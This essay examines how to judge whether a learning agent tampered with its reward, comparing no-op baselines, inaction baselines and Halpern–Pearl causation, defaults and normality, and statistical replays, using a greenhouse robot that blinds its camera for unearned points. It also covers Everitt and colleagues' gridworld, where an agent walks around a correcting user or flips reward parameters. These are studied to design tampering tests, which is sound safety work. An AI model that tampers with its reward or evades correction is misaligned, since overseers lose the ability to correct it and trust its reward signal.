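Another way to score temporary damage is by how hard it is to reverse. Krakovna explains on AXRP that an agent that breaks a vase it could mend still incurs a penalty if reachability is discounted, because mending takes time. With a discount of one per cent per step, a closed shutter that the robot could open in one step incurs a penalty of about 0.01. The penalty depends on how many steps it would take to get the camera working again, so it would be the same whether the robot opened the shutter at once or left it closed all morning.

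None of these measures includes the reward. The program overcounted by nine trays at each of ten steps, so the robot received 90 points it hadn't earned, and it kept them when it opened the shutter. To determine how many of those points the robot caused, the judge should compare the *errors* in the two histories rather than the rewards, because watering raises the reward too. If fog would have blacked out the picture for four of those ten steps anyway, the robot is responsible for 54 of the 90 points.

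The amount also depends on when the shutter was closed. At night, when the program computes no rewards, ten dark steps add nothing.

| What the verdict is about | Shutter closed by day | Shutter closed at night | Screw loosened, then tightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera at noon | cleared | cleared | cleared |
| The camera at any time | charged | charged | cleared |
| Reward from false readings | charged, 90 points | cleared | cleared |

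Reward tampering concerns the gap between observed and intended reward, so the last row is closest to what the designers want to know. By that standard, closing the shutter during the day counts as tampering, unless the designers had asked the robot to close it, for instance to protect the lens during cleaning. From the state of the camera at noon, they can learn only whether it needs repair. If the robot was learning from its rewards that morning, opening the shutter did not undo what it had learned from the extra 90 points.

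## Damage that would have happened anyway

If fog would have darkened the picture for four of the ten steps anyway, the robot that closed the shutter is held responsible for only 54 of its 90 unearned points. That figure is a fair measure of how much worse the robot made things, but it doesn't show what darkened the picture during those four steps.

Every comparison with a no-op has this gap, because it is a but-for test. The stepwise-inaction baseline applies that test to one action at a time, and the inaction baseline applies it to the robot's whole history at once. (The starting-state baseline doesn't replace any action, so it isn't a but-for test.)

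The but-for test fails when two things could each have caused the damage alone. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, calls this redundant causation. In *preemption*, one of them causes the damage, and the other would have caused it otherwise. In symmetrical cases, usually called *overdetermination*, there is equal reason to call either one a cause.

### A second program waiting to cover the lens

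Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, illustrate preemption with an assassin who poisons a victim's drink while a backup stands ready to do it instead. In the greenhouse, suppose the robot pushes a cap over the lens. A second program, which earns the same reward, controls a shutter and closes it if the robot leaves the lens uncovered. The assassins' equations fit this case:

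```
A = 1                 the robot covers the lens
R = 1                 the second program is ready
B = (1 − A) × R       the second program closes the shutter
D = max(A, B)         the picture is dark
```

These are *structural equations*. Each works like an assignment in a computer program, so changing A changes B, but changing B directly does not change A. To find out what would have happened otherwise, we replace one equation with a fixed value and recompute the rest. What actually happened is B = 0 and D = 1. If we set A to 0, B becomes 1 and D is still 1, so the dark picture does not depend on the robot.

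Under the starting-state baseline, the robot is responsible for the damage because the lens was clear at dawn. The second program would be responsible too, even though it did nothing. Under the inaction baseline, the robot is not responsible, because the second program would have closed the shutter if the robot had idled all morning.

Under the stepwise baseline, the robot's penalty depends on how fast the second program is, even though the robot does exactly the same thing in every case. If the program closes the shutter within the same step, the picture is dark after the no-op too, and the robot gets no penalty. If it needs one more step, the picture is still clear right after the no-op, so the robot gets the full penalty. Adding rollouts with a discount of 0.9 reduces that penalty to 0.1, because the camera would have worked for only one more step. A delay of *n* steps gives a penalty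 of 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.52 for seven steps.

Most people would easily decide who covered the lens. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl describe two fires advancing on a house and note that many juries would blame the fire that reached it first, even if the other would certainly have burned the house down.

The backup cause can also be the robot's own later action. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, look for causes in a log of actions. They delete the first part of the log, drop any later actions that have become impossible, and check whether the outcome still occurs. Suppose the robot sprays the lens twice. If we delete the first spray, the second still muddies the lens, so the definition counts both sprays together as the cause, although the first had already done the damage. Liu and Belle concede that counterfactual tests handle preemption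 badly. Under the inaction baseline, the robot is at least held responsible for the damage, because the baseline removes both sprays.

### Two robots spraying at once

Suppose two robots spray the lens in the same step, and either spray, S₁ or S₂, would have covered it alone, so D = max(S₁, S₂). If either robot had idled, the other would still have muddied the lens, so under both inaction baselines neither robot counts as having damaged it. Under the starting-state baseline both do, but so would a third robot parked at the far end of the row.

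Lewis doesn't use symmetrical cases to test theories of causation, because it is unclear whether we should call each candidate a cause or only the combination. The greenhouse designers do have to judge such cases. If they compare each robot's action with a no-op, two robots that always spray together can repeatedly muddy the lens and neither will count as having damaged it, because the other's spray would have muddied it anyway.

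### Describing the damage more exactly

One reply keeps the but-for test and describes the damage in more detail. Without the robot's cap, a shutter would have darkened the picture one step later. That would have been a different event, so the event that did occur depended on the robot. Lewis gives the example of Ned Kelly, who would have died eventually if he had not been hanged, but would have died a different death.

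It is hard to say how much an event can change before it becomes a different event. The philosopher L. A. Paul avoids the problem by asking whether, without the cause, the effect would have happened later or not at all. Lewis extends this to any difference in when or how the effect happens.

The stepwise baseline without rollouts already includes something like Paul's test, since its result depends on whether the lens would have been dark *by this step*. This is why it penalizes the robot when the second program is slow. Lewis's extension also handles the case of the two sprayers, because the mud would have been thinner without either of them.

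A more detailed comparison doesn't help if the backup program would have done exactly what the robot did. Suppose the robot closes the shutter, and the backup would have closed it in the same step. What happened is then identical to what would have happened otherwise, so by this comparison the robot still did no damage.

Describing the damage in more detail also brings in unwanted causes. Lewis's example is a poison that works more slowly on a full stomach, so the victim's dinner affects the time of death. In the greenhouse, a robot watering the far trays makes the air slightly damper, so the mud on the lens dries a little later. Even a robot that protects the camera can count as a cause of the damage. If it knocks a clump of moss aside and the moss slides back over the lens two steps later, the lens goes dark at a different time than it would have without the robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia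 of Philosophy cites a similar case from Bennett, in which December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. People would ordinarily call the rain a cause of the delay, but not of the fire.

Under Paul's "later or not at all" version, the robot that delayed the moss is not to blame. Lewis rejects this version because it treats hastening and delaying differently, but that seems to be an advantage when judging damage to a camera. Designers want to know who hastened the damage, and have no complaint against a robot that delayed it.

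Lewis thinks we can usually ignore tiny differences, such as the one the damp air makes, and can otherwise ask which candidate made the larger difference. The designers could measure these differences in reward. With three wet trays, covering the lens one step early adds nine unearned points, and the damp air adds none. But covering the lens in the same step that the backup would have covered it also adds none.

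Lewis therefore varies the cause as well as the effect. Suppose the robot and the second program both tell the shutter to close, and the shutter always obeys the robot. The picture would have been different if the robot had told the shutter to close halfway, but not if the second program had. This identifies the robot as the cause, but only if we ignore larger changes. For example, if the second program had sent its command a step before the robot, the shutter would have obeyed it.

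### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl keep the same description of the damage but change what we hold fixed. As things stand, the dark picture doesn't depend on the robot, but it would if the second program were disabled. It is hard to decide which suppositions of this kind to allow, because the dark picture would likewise depend on the second program if the robot were disabled.

Their 2005 definition, as Halpern and Hitchcock present it, has three clauses. Write [X = x′]φ for "φ would be true if we set X to x′". Then X = x is an *actual cause* of an outcome φ if

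- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** The model's variables can be split into a group Z, which includes X, and the rest, W, so that for some values x′ and w
  - (a) [X = x′, W = w] not-φ
  - (b) [X = x, W′ = w, Z′ = z\*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for the actual values.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The variables in Z form the path from the cause to the outcome, and those in W lie off that path. AC2(a) is the but-for test with the variables in W set to w. AC2(b) checks that these settings aren't causing the damage themselves or hiding a break in the path. It requires the outcome to follow whenever the cause is in place, even if we undo some of the settings or return parts of the path to their actual values. AC3 removes irrelevant details from the cause. Without it, "covered the lens and beeped" would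 be a cause of the dark picture.

For the robot with the cap, let Z contain A and D, and let W contain R and B at their actual values, 1 and 0. If we set A to 0 and keep B at 0, then D = 0, which satisfies (a). With A = 1, the picture is dark whatever we do to R and B, which satisfies (b). So the robot caused the dark picture. In a simulator, the designers would replace the robot's action with a no-op and replay what the second program actually did, instead of letting that program react.

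The second program's readiness, R = 1, doesn't qualify. The outcome depends on R only if we set A to 0. Clause (b) then requires the picture to stay dark with A = 0, R = 1 and B returned to its actual value of 0, but in that case nothing covers the lens.

In the two-sprayer case, we can put S₂ in W and set it to 0. The lens is then muddy if the first robot sprays and clean if it doesn't, so the first spray is a cause. The same argument works for the second spray, so both robots count as having caused the damage under this definition.

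Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplifies AC2 by allowing the side variables to take only their actual values, which makes (b) unnecessary. The verdict on the cap is the same, because B was already at its actual value. With the two sprayers, we can no longer suppose that the other robot didn't spray, so neither spray is a cause by itself. The two sprays together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause".

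If the designers charge every robot that is part of a cause, the two versions give the same verdict on these robots. The verdicts can differ when the sprays are unequal, as in this adaptation of Halpern's example of two companies polluting a river. Suppose it takes 80 grams of mud to cover the lens, and one robot throws 100 grams while the other throws 60. The modified definition charges only the first robot. The 2005 definition also charges the second if the first could have thrown, say, 40 grams, because the second robot's mud would then have made the difference. If the first robot could throw only 100 grams or nothing, the 2005 definition doesn't charge the second, so adding a pressure setting to one robot can change the verdict on the other.

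Verdicts also depend on which variables the model contains. Suppose muddy water is running down a gutter towards the camera lens. The robot turns a valve that diverts the water into a second gutter, but the two gutters join again just above the camera. The water would have reached the lens anyway, so the robot is rightly cleared under a no-op comparison. If the model has a separate variable for each gutter, we can hold the first gutter dry, as it actually was, and undo the turn of the valve. No water then reaches the lens, so the robot counts as a cause of the damage under both versions of the definition. If the model instead has a single variable for the water's route, the robot is cleared under both.

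Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that this sort of failure is built into counterfactual accounts, because the strategy that solves preemption and overdetermination gives wrong results for switches. The greenhouse example supports their argument, since holding the first gutter dry is the same step as holding the second program idle, and the equations alone don't tell us when to take it. Halpern and Pearl welcome the dependence on a model because it turns a dispute about causes into one about which model represents the world better, but Liu and Belle call it the definition's most severe problem. This dependence gives a judge at least a reason to settle the variables before looking at what the robot did.

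### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. The *degree of responsibility* of an act is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the outcome depends on the act. If the act isn't a cause at all, the degree is 0. With two sprayers, we have to remove one spray before the other matters, so k = 1 and each robot gets 1/2.

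The robot with the cap has a degree of responsibility of 1, because the second program was in fact idle and supposing that it stays idle changes nothing. But Chockler and Halpern allow a judge to reject unreasonable suppositions, and this may be one, because a program that is ready but does nothing when the lens is uncovered isn't following its code. If we reject that supposition, we have to suppose that the program wasn't ready. That is one change, so the robot's degree falls to 1/2.

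Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of the damage. If the lens goes dark only when both robots spray, each robot has a degree of 1. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, each voter has a degree of 1/6, for a total of nearly 2.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that the measure considers only the smallest group that could have changed the outcome. Suppose three robots all spray mud at the lens. Robot 3 sprays enough to cover it by itself, while robots 1 and 2 can cover it only together. The lens would have stayed clean only if robot 3 and one of the others had held back. Each robot belongs to at least one such pair, so the measure gives all three 1/2, even though robot 3 belongs to both pairs.

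The paper instead uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that takes every group into account. It gives robot 3 two-thirds and the others one-sixth each. These figures do add up to one, so the designers could use them to divide 90 unearned points into 60, 15 and 15.

### One fixed alternative, or any alternative

Clause AC2(a) requires only that *some* value x′ would have avoided the damage, whereas a no-op baseline fixes x′ in advance as the no-op. The difference hasn't mattered so far in this section, because the no-op would have avoided the damage in every case.

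The Halpern–Pearl definition of causation helps with the robot that unbolts the camera, saves it from a falling branch and then drops it. Under both inaction baselines, the robot did not damage the camera. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, opening its gripper caused the damage, because it could have held on instead. Halpern shows that an act is a cause under every version of the definition if any alternative to it would have prevented the outcome.

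The same freedom causes trouble when the robot does nothing. Suppose moss slides towards the lens again, and the robot stands idle instead of knocking it aside with a jet of water. Under a no-op baseline, idling can't count as causing the damage. The Halpern–Pearl definition allows the jet as x′, so under that definition idling did cause it. If twelve idle robots were within range, each caused the damage, with a degree of responsibility of 1.

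| Case | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction | Halpern–Pearl (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot covers the lens, backup would act in the same step | charged | cleared | cleared | charged |
| Robot covers the lens, backup would act one step later | charged | cleared | charged (0.1 with rollouts) | charged |
| Two robots spray at once | both charged | both cleared | both cleared | both charged |
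| Robot idles while moss covers the lens | charged | cleared | cleared | charged |

The starting-state test gives the same verdicts as the Halpern–Pearl test here, but their verdicts differ when no action by the robot could have helped, as on the foggy night.

The designers could combine the two approaches by holding other causes fixed, as Halpern and Pearl do, but accepting only the no-op as the alternative. Under this test, both sprayers and the robot with the cap would count as having damaged the sensor, but the robot that stood idle under the moss would not. Neither would the robot that dropped the camera, unless the designers changed their inaction policy.

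If they instead allow any alternative, they need a reason to disregard the jet of water when judging the idle robot. Halpern and Hitchcock look for such a reason in a normality ordering, which ranks possible situations by how normal they are and so limits which alternatives count.

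## Damage by failing to act: when doing nothing is not a neutral default

Judged against a no-op default, the robot that stood idle while moss grew over its lens did not damage its sensor. Few people would object to that judgment if the robot's only job was to water seedlings. The same default gives a much stranger result when the reward is wrong from the start and someone is waiting to correct it.

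### Walking around the user

Everitt and colleagues built such a case into their gridworld of rocks and diamonds. The agent pushes objects by walking into them, and the designers want it to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. Two parameters, each either −1 or +1, set the reward:

observed reward = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The two parameters start with their values swapped, so the agent earns points for rocks. Each parameter has its own square on the grid and changes sign when the agent stands there. If the agent steps onto the user's square, both parameters take their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The user stands next to the agent's starting square, on the direct route to everything else, so the agent can only miss the user by taking a detour.

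The designers rely on the agent not walking around the user and not visiting the parameter squares. An agent that does either is tampering. An agent that scores its plans with its present reward function has a reason to walk around the user, because it can foresee that a corrected function would make it gather diamonds later, which the present function counts as a loss.

An agent that takes the no-op at every step never meets the user either, so its reward function still favours rocks at the end. Because the fault exists with or without the detour, the agent that took the detour counts as having done no damage under the no-op default. So does an agent that flips the diamond parameter to +1 to earn points for both kinds of object. Its reward function still has one wrong parameter, but it would have had two if the agent had idled.

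The verdicts change if the baseline is the paper's *safe policy*, under which the agent goes to the user and stays there. The user then corrects the function, so a judge can hold an agent responsible for leaving it wrong.

| What the agent does | Breaks the designers' conditions | No-op default | Safe-policy default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks around the user and gathers rocks | yes | cleared | charged |
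| Flips the diamond parameter and gathers both | yes | cleared | charged |
| Passes the user and gathers diamonds | no | cleared | cleared |
| Never moves | no | cleared | charged |

The last row shows that the safe policy is stricter than the designers' own conditions. An agent that never moves has neither avoided the user nor touched a parameter, yet the safe-policy default counts it as having caused damage. That is fair only if going to the user was part of the agent's job, which simulating the gridworld cannot determine.

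### The counterfactual reward function

In the paper, the safe policy is part of a training method that Armstrong and O'Rourke, among others, had proposed earlier. The agent first learns how the user updates the reward function. It then predicts what the function would have become under the safe policy, and pursues that *counterfactual reward function* without having to follow the safe policy itself. In the gridworld, it predicts a function that rewards diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. It gains nothing by walking around the user, because the function this would protect no longer sets its goal. If the designers had used the no-op policy for the prediction, the predicted function would still reward rocks, and the agent would gather rocks.

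The prediction is reliable only if the user's updates work the same way in both histories. The agent may also seek more information about what the user would have done, and the paper warns that it could do so in harmful ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

The method's main drawback is that the agent may ignore a real update if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Suppose the greenhouse designers see the robot flattening seedlings with its water jet, so they change the program to give no points for flattened trays. If the robot had spent the morning parked beside them, they would have had no reason to change the program. The robot therefore acts as if the program had not changed. A judge who uses the same default can also miss damage. If the robot blocks this update, the program lacks it both in what actually happened and in the history where the robot stayed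 parked, so the judge clears the robot.

### Which alternatives are normal enough to count

The safe policy depends on an idea of what the agent was supposed to do. Halpern and Hitchcock formalize how such ideas affect causal judgments. They rank complete situations by how normal they are, writing *s* ⪰ *s′* when *s* is at least as normal as *s′*, and *s* ≻ *s′* when it is strictly more normal. They then add to the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation the requirement that the alternative situation in which the damage does not happen be at least as normal as what actually happened.

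A lit match and the oxygen in the air are both necessary for a fire, but we usually name only the match as the cause. On this account, we do so because a world without the match is normal and a world without oxygen is not. If the fire started in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the oxygen would count as a cause too.

The equations determine what would have happened, and the ranking only determines which of those outcomes matter. Some situations may also be incomparable, for instance because one is better by one standard and worse by another. An alternative that is incomparable with what happened doesn't count.

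Halpern and Hitchcock apply this to a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot, dry weather. The neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and they die. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the equation is

flowers die = hot × (1 − watered)

The flowers would have lived if either the weather had been cool or the neighbour had watered them. The original definition therefore counts both the heat and the neighbour's inaction as causes, and the equation gives no reason to treat them differently.

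The greenhouse version has the same equation. Water drips from the roof onto the lens, which makes every tray look dark. The robot sees the drip, could slide the camera out of its way, and stays where it is. Three situations matter:

- *Actual*: water drips, the robot idles, the picture goes dark.
- *Dry*: no water drips, the robot idles, the picture stays clear.
- *Moved*: water drips, the robot moves the camera, the picture stays clear.

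We compare *Actual* with *Dry* to show that the drip caused the dark picture, and with *Moved* to show that the robot's idling caused it. We may make the second comparison only if *Moved* is at least as normal as *Actual*.

### Four views on omissions

Philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour caused the flowers to die, although they agree on all the facts. Halpern and Hitchcock represent four positions as four rankings. In greenhouse terms, they are:

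| View | Holders | Ranking | Verdict on the idle robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | Beebee, Moore | *Dry* ≻ *Actual* ≻ *Moved* | cleared |
| Omissions are always causes | Lewis, Schaffer | *Dry* and *Moved* about equally normal, both ⪰ *Actual* | charged |
| Omissions are secondary causes | Dowe, Hall | *Dry* ≻ *Moved* ⪰ *Actual* | charged, but less than the drip |
| Omissions are causes if they breach a norm | McGrath | *Moved* ⪰ *Actual* only if the robot was supposed to move the camera | depends on its duties |

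The third view requires a graded verdict. Halpern and Hitchcock rank each cause by the most normal situation that shows it is a cause. *Dry* is more normal than *Moved*, so the drip is a better candidate for "the" cause than the robot's idling.

On the second view, every neighbour on the street helped to kill the flowers, including those nobody had asked to water them. On McGrath's narrower view, a neighbour is a cause if there was a promise or a standing agreement to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock add a case with no agreement, in which the neighbour sees the flowers wilting, knows how much the owner loves them, and could water them with almost no effort. The greenhouse robot is in a similar position if it can see the drip and move the camera in one step, so a judge who accepts that case can't clear the robot merely because nobody gave it the job.

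A designer who ranks the no-op as the most normal action has adopted the first view, perhaps without noticing. Whenever the robot idles, every alternative is less normal than idling, so no alternative counts and the robot can never be a cause. When the robot acts, the no-op is always available as a more normal alternative.

This ranking is still more useful than a plain no-op comparison. Suppose the robot unbolts the camera, lifts it away from a falling branch, and then opens its gripper. Under the no-op comparison, the judge clears the robot because the gripper also opens without power. Under the ranking, holding on is as normal as letting go, since both are actions, so the judge may compare the outcome with holding on and blame the robot. But if the robot drops the camera by taking the no-op instead, holding on is less normal than what happened, so the judge clears the robot even though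 the camera still hits the floor.

In the abstract of a seminar talk, the philosopher Kaiserman proposes a stricter rule. We list the supposed cause and the events that could have occurred in its place, then compare what happened only with a highest-ranked event on that list. If the no-op ranks highest, this is the same as the no-op comparison. If the designers rank "move the camera" highest whenever water is dripping, they have in effect written an inaction policy that includes moving the camera, and an idle robot counts as having caused the damage.

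### Where the default could come from

Halpern and Hitchcock leave open what makes a situation normal. It could be frequency, morality, law, an institution's policy, or how a machine is supposed to work. *The Metaphysics of Causation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the idea that causation is relative to a default back to Hart and Honoré's work on causation in the law. For the robot and the drip, the designers could base the default on inaction, the robot's usual behaviour, its assigned duties, or what its operator expected.

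Inaction works best as a baseline when nobody has asked the machine to look after anything. Newtonian mechanics has a similar default, in which a body keeps moving uniformly unless something disturbs it. If a robot's only job is to water trays, and it idles because all the trays are wet, people can reasonably blame the roof rather than the robot for damage to its sensor.

Usual behaviour is a good default when a robot with a long record suddenly departs from it. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives the example of someone who leaves work at 5:30 as usual, runs into unusually bad traffic, and gets home at 6:10 instead of 6:00. We blame the traffic, although leaving at 5:20 would have helped too. Suppose the robot has slid the camera away from the drip on forty wet mornings and fails to do so on the forty-first. Given that record, *Moved* is the normal situation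 even if no one ever wrote the task down. The designers must still choose whose behaviour counts as usual, because this robot's habit may be rare among other robots of the same model.

A duty is most useful when many agents could have helped. Halpern imagines a hospital with 100 doctors and a patient called Billy. Only one doctor has the job of treating Billy, and that doctor forgets. Any of the other 99 could have given the medicine, but it seems wrong to say that they all caused Billy to stay ill. Halpern gives each situation a numerical rank, with lower numbers for more normal situations. The same ranks work for twelve robots and one camera:

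| Rank | Situation | Hospital: number of such situations | Greenhouse: number of such situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no one has the job, no one does it | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | one has the job and does it | 100 | 12 |
| 2 | one has the job, no one does it | 100 | 12 |
| 3 | one has the job, a different one does it | 9,900 | 132 |

What happened has rank 2. The situation in which the assigned robot moves the camera has rank 1, so it counts as an alternative, and that robot is a cause. A situation in which one of the other eleven robots moves the camera has rank 3, so it doesn't count. A fixed list of far-fetched situations could not make this distinction, because whether robot 7 moving the camera is a reasonable alternative depends on whether robot 7 has the job that day.

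Expectation matters most when someone has relied on it. Suppose the operator has watched the robot protect the camera for weeks and therefore cancels an order for a waterproof cover. No written rule requires the robot to keep protecting the camera, but if it stops, the camera is exposed because the operator counted on the robot. It is hard to find out what the operator expected, because people are often vague about this until something surprises them, and two operators may have expected different things.

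These defaults give different verdicts on the same idle robot:

| History of the robot that idles under the drip | Absence of action | Usual behaviour | Assigned duty | Operator's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the job and has always done it | cleared | charged | charged | charged |
| No such job, but has always done it, and the operator relies on it | cleared | charged | cleared | charged |
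| Has the job, has long neglected it, and the operator hasn't noticed | cleared | cleared | charged | charged |
| Has the job, has long neglected it, and the operator has given up hope | cleared | cleared | charged | cleared |

Only a duty gives the right answer in both of the last two rows. It seems the best of the four for judging damage to a reward sensor, provided the designers wrote the duty down before the damage occurred. It is weakest in the second row, where the robot abandons a task that others had come to depend on.

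### Problems with each default

It isn't always clear what counts as inaction. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding their breath has done something or has merely not breathed. The robot's gripper raises the same question, because the robot needs power to keep holding the camera still. Even if a list of commands specifies which one is the no-op, it can remain unclear whether holding still is more like acting or doing nothing. This ambiguity is a serious problem for the first view, which always treats omissions as more normal than actions. It matters less for a duty, since "keep hold of the camera" is clear enough whether or not holding on is an action.

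A duty can be circular, however. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a norm such as "don't cause problems" can't help us decide who caused a problem, because we would need that answer before we could say who broke the norm. For the same reason, "do not tamper with your reward sensor" is useless as a default in a test for tampering. The prose definition of reward-function tampering from Everitt and colleagues is nearly circular in this way, since the conditions it mentions typically include that the agent does not tamper with the source code. Their gridworld avoids the problem, because anyone with a record of which squares the agent visited can check whether it walked around the user without first deciding whether it tampered. The duty "move the camera when water falls on it" isn't circular either.

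A different weakness of usual behaviour is that the agent can change it. In a footnote, Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a question from Jonathan Livengood about a neighbour who agrees to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. They consider whether people could escape responsibility by building up a reputation for negligence. They suspect that the neighbour would be just as blameworthy morally, but that people would see the neighbour as less of a cause and assign some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing badly.

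That answer is worrying for an agent that learns from its reward. Each time the robot leaves the camera under the drip, the picture darkens and the observed reward goes up, so training strengthens the habit of leaving it there. After enough wet mornings, this neglect is the robot's usual behaviour, so it no longer counts as damage under the usual-behaviour default. The designers could instead base the default on a record made before the robot began learning from the camera, as long as its job hasn't changed since. An expectation that changes with the robot's conduct can weaken in the same way, as the last row of the table shows.

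### The case against defaults

Blanchard and Schaffer's *Cause without Default* (2017) rejects defaults of every kind. Fischer's *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement* sets out three strands of their criticism.

One view is that defaults are unnecessary, because a well-built causal model already excludes the causes that defaults are meant to exclude. Suppose some flowers die that either the gardener or the Queen of England could have watered. We blame only the gardener. Blanchard and Schaffer explain this with a rule that a model should leave out possibilities we aren't willing to take seriously. We don't take seriously the possibility that the Queen would water the flowers, so the model shouldn't contain a variable for it, and without that variable the Queen can't be a cause. The designers could likewise leave eleven of the twelve robots out of their model.

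They also complain that normality mixes standards that may conflict, and that it comes "close to a free parameter" that theorists can adjust to get whatever result they want. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, adds that normality rankings predict conflicting intuitions in cases where people's judgements are firm. The robot that has long neglected its job seems to be an example. *Moved* is more normal than *Actual* judged by duty, but less normal judged by frequency. If the designers use both standards and give neither priority, the two situations are incomparable and the robot isn't blamed, although most people would readily blame it.

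Blanchard and Schaffer's remaining argument is that people name rule-breakers as causes more readily because of bias. The standard evidence is a story by Knobe and Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none for an important message. Only assistants are allowed to take the pens. People rated their agreement that each had caused the problem on a scale from −3 to +3, averaging 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. When Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 4.05 and 2.51. The difference was still statistically significant, but 4.05 is almost exactly the midpoint, so people no longer agreed on average that the professor had caused the problem. The experiments show that rules influence causal judgements, but they can't show whether that influence is a mistake.

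Fischer replies that leaving out unserious possibilities only moves the problem. Someone who believes that the Queen is in charge of the flowers, and that the gardener is not supposed to water them, will build a model that includes the Queen and omits the gardener. Ideas about what is normal then shape the whole model, whereas a ranking would keep them in one place where others could see them.

This matters when people disagree. Fischer's example is a dispute over whether rescue ships in the central Mediterranean led to more deaths by encouraging riskier crossings. If one side leaves a factor out of its model, the other can't tell whether that side thinks the factor made no difference or thinks that changing it is out of the question. Similarly, the greenhouse robot's manufacturer might submit a model with no variable for moving the camera. The manufacturer may believe that the water would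 have reached the lens even if the robot had moved the camera, or that no one should expect a watering robot to rescue cameras. A simulator can check only the first belief. If both sides have to include the variable and state their defaults separately, they can find out which of these beliefs they disagree about.

Fischer is less convinced by how Halpern and Hitchcock represent the four views. They capture Moore's denial that omissions are causes by ranking omissions as more normal than actions, but Fischer doubts that Moore would accept that ranking in general. Some actions are more normal than their omission, since people breathe more often than not and the law requires us to help those whose lives are in danger. Moore's objection is about what kind of thing can be a cause, so the ranking reproduces Moore's verdicts but not the reasons for them.

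Halpern and Hitchcock answer the complaint that defaults make causation subjective by arguing that the equations remain objective once we have chosen suitable variables. We use defaults only afterwards, when we attribute responsibility for a particular outcome, and we can argue about which default to choose, as when a lawyer has to defend one in court.

Schaffer's contrastive account of causation lets us report the facts without choosing a default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on this account, causal claims with their alternatives spelled out are true or false regardless of context. The robot's idling *rather than moving the camera* caused the dark picture, but its idling *rather than driving left* did not. A simulator can establish both facts, and the manufacturer and the operator can accept them. To classify the idling as tampering, they would still have to agree that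 moving the camera is the alternative that matters.

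## Estimating the comparison when chance and other agents play a part

A simulator can show what would have happened if the robot had moved the camera, provided that only one outcome was possible in the greenhouse. But real sensors fail partly by chance, and the people and machines around them don't do the same thing every day. The no-op therefore has many possible outcomes by morning, and the camera survives in only some of them.

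Suppose the camera's cable has a worn connector that sometimes slips by itself, and more often after a jolt. At step 1 the robot drives over a loose floor plate and jolts the cable. By noon the connector has slipped and the picture has gone black, so every tray looks wet. The judge rewinds the simulator to step 1, replaces the drive with a no-op and runs it to noon once, and this time the connector doesn't slip.

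That result is nearly useless as evidence about the robot. Suppose the connector slips on 12 per cent of mornings when nothing jolts it. A single no-op run then ends with a working camera 88 times in 100, so the judge will probably blame the robot. But the judge would be just as likely to blame it if jolts had no effect on the connector, because the run's outcome depends mostly on how rare slips are.

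### Replaying the same luck

One remedy is to keep the luck of that morning and change only the action. A simulator gets its chance events from a generator that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a fixed list of random-looking numbers. The same seed always produces the same list. Suppose the simulator draws a number *u* between 0 and 1 for the connector, which slips if

- *u* < 0.30 after a jolt
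- *u* < 0.12 after a no-op.

The judge's verdict on this particular morning depends on the morning's number. If the number was 0.20, the jolt made the connector slip, so the judge holds the robot responsible. If it was 0.05, the connector would have slipped anyway, so the judge clears the robot.

Each chance event must get the same random number with or without the spray. If the simulator takes numbers from one list in order, and a spray uses an extra number to decide where a droplet lands, every later event gets a different number. Fog that came at step 5 without the spray may then come at step 8, and the judge will blame the spray for the change. Giving each kind of event its own number at each step prevents this.

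Other agents need numbers too. Suppose a gardener sometimes pushes the connector back in. If the number fixes what the gardener *did*, the replay leaves out a gardener who would have behaved differently without the noise of the floor plate. It should instead fix how the gardener would respond to each thing that might happen, such as "comes if the plate bangs, otherwise stays away". (Backup causes can then step in as well, so the but-for test has its usual trouble with them.)

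A real greenhouse is harder to judge because it has no seed to look up. The judge knows only that the connector slipped after the jolt, so *u* was somewhere below 0.30. The simulator could also have been written so that after a no-op the connector slips if *u* > 0.88. It would still slip on 12 per cent of idle mornings, so both versions would match any record of failures equally well. But in the second version, whenever the connector slips after a jolt, it would not have slipped after a no-op, so the judge would always blame the robot for the slip. The judge can choose between the two versions only by knowing how connectors work. A jolt adds to the strain on a connector that is already working loose, which favours the first version.

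### Counting failures over many runs

The other remedy is to compare how often the camera fails after each action, rather than what would happen on one particular morning. The judge runs the simulator 100 times from step 1 with the drive and 100 times with the no-op, using fresh random numbers for each run. In both sets, the robot idles after step 1.

| Action at step 1 | Camera fails | Camera works |
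|---|---|---|
| Drive over the plate | 30 | 70 |
| No-op | 12 | 88 |

The failure rate is higher by 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. Another 200 runs would give a slightly different figure, so the judge also needs the standard error:

√(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100) ≈ 0.056

The 95 per cent interval is 0.18 ± 1.96 × 0.056, or roughly 0.07 to 0.29. It excludes zero, so the judge can be fairly confident that the drive makes failure more likely in the simulator. The interval doesn't account for errors in the simulator.

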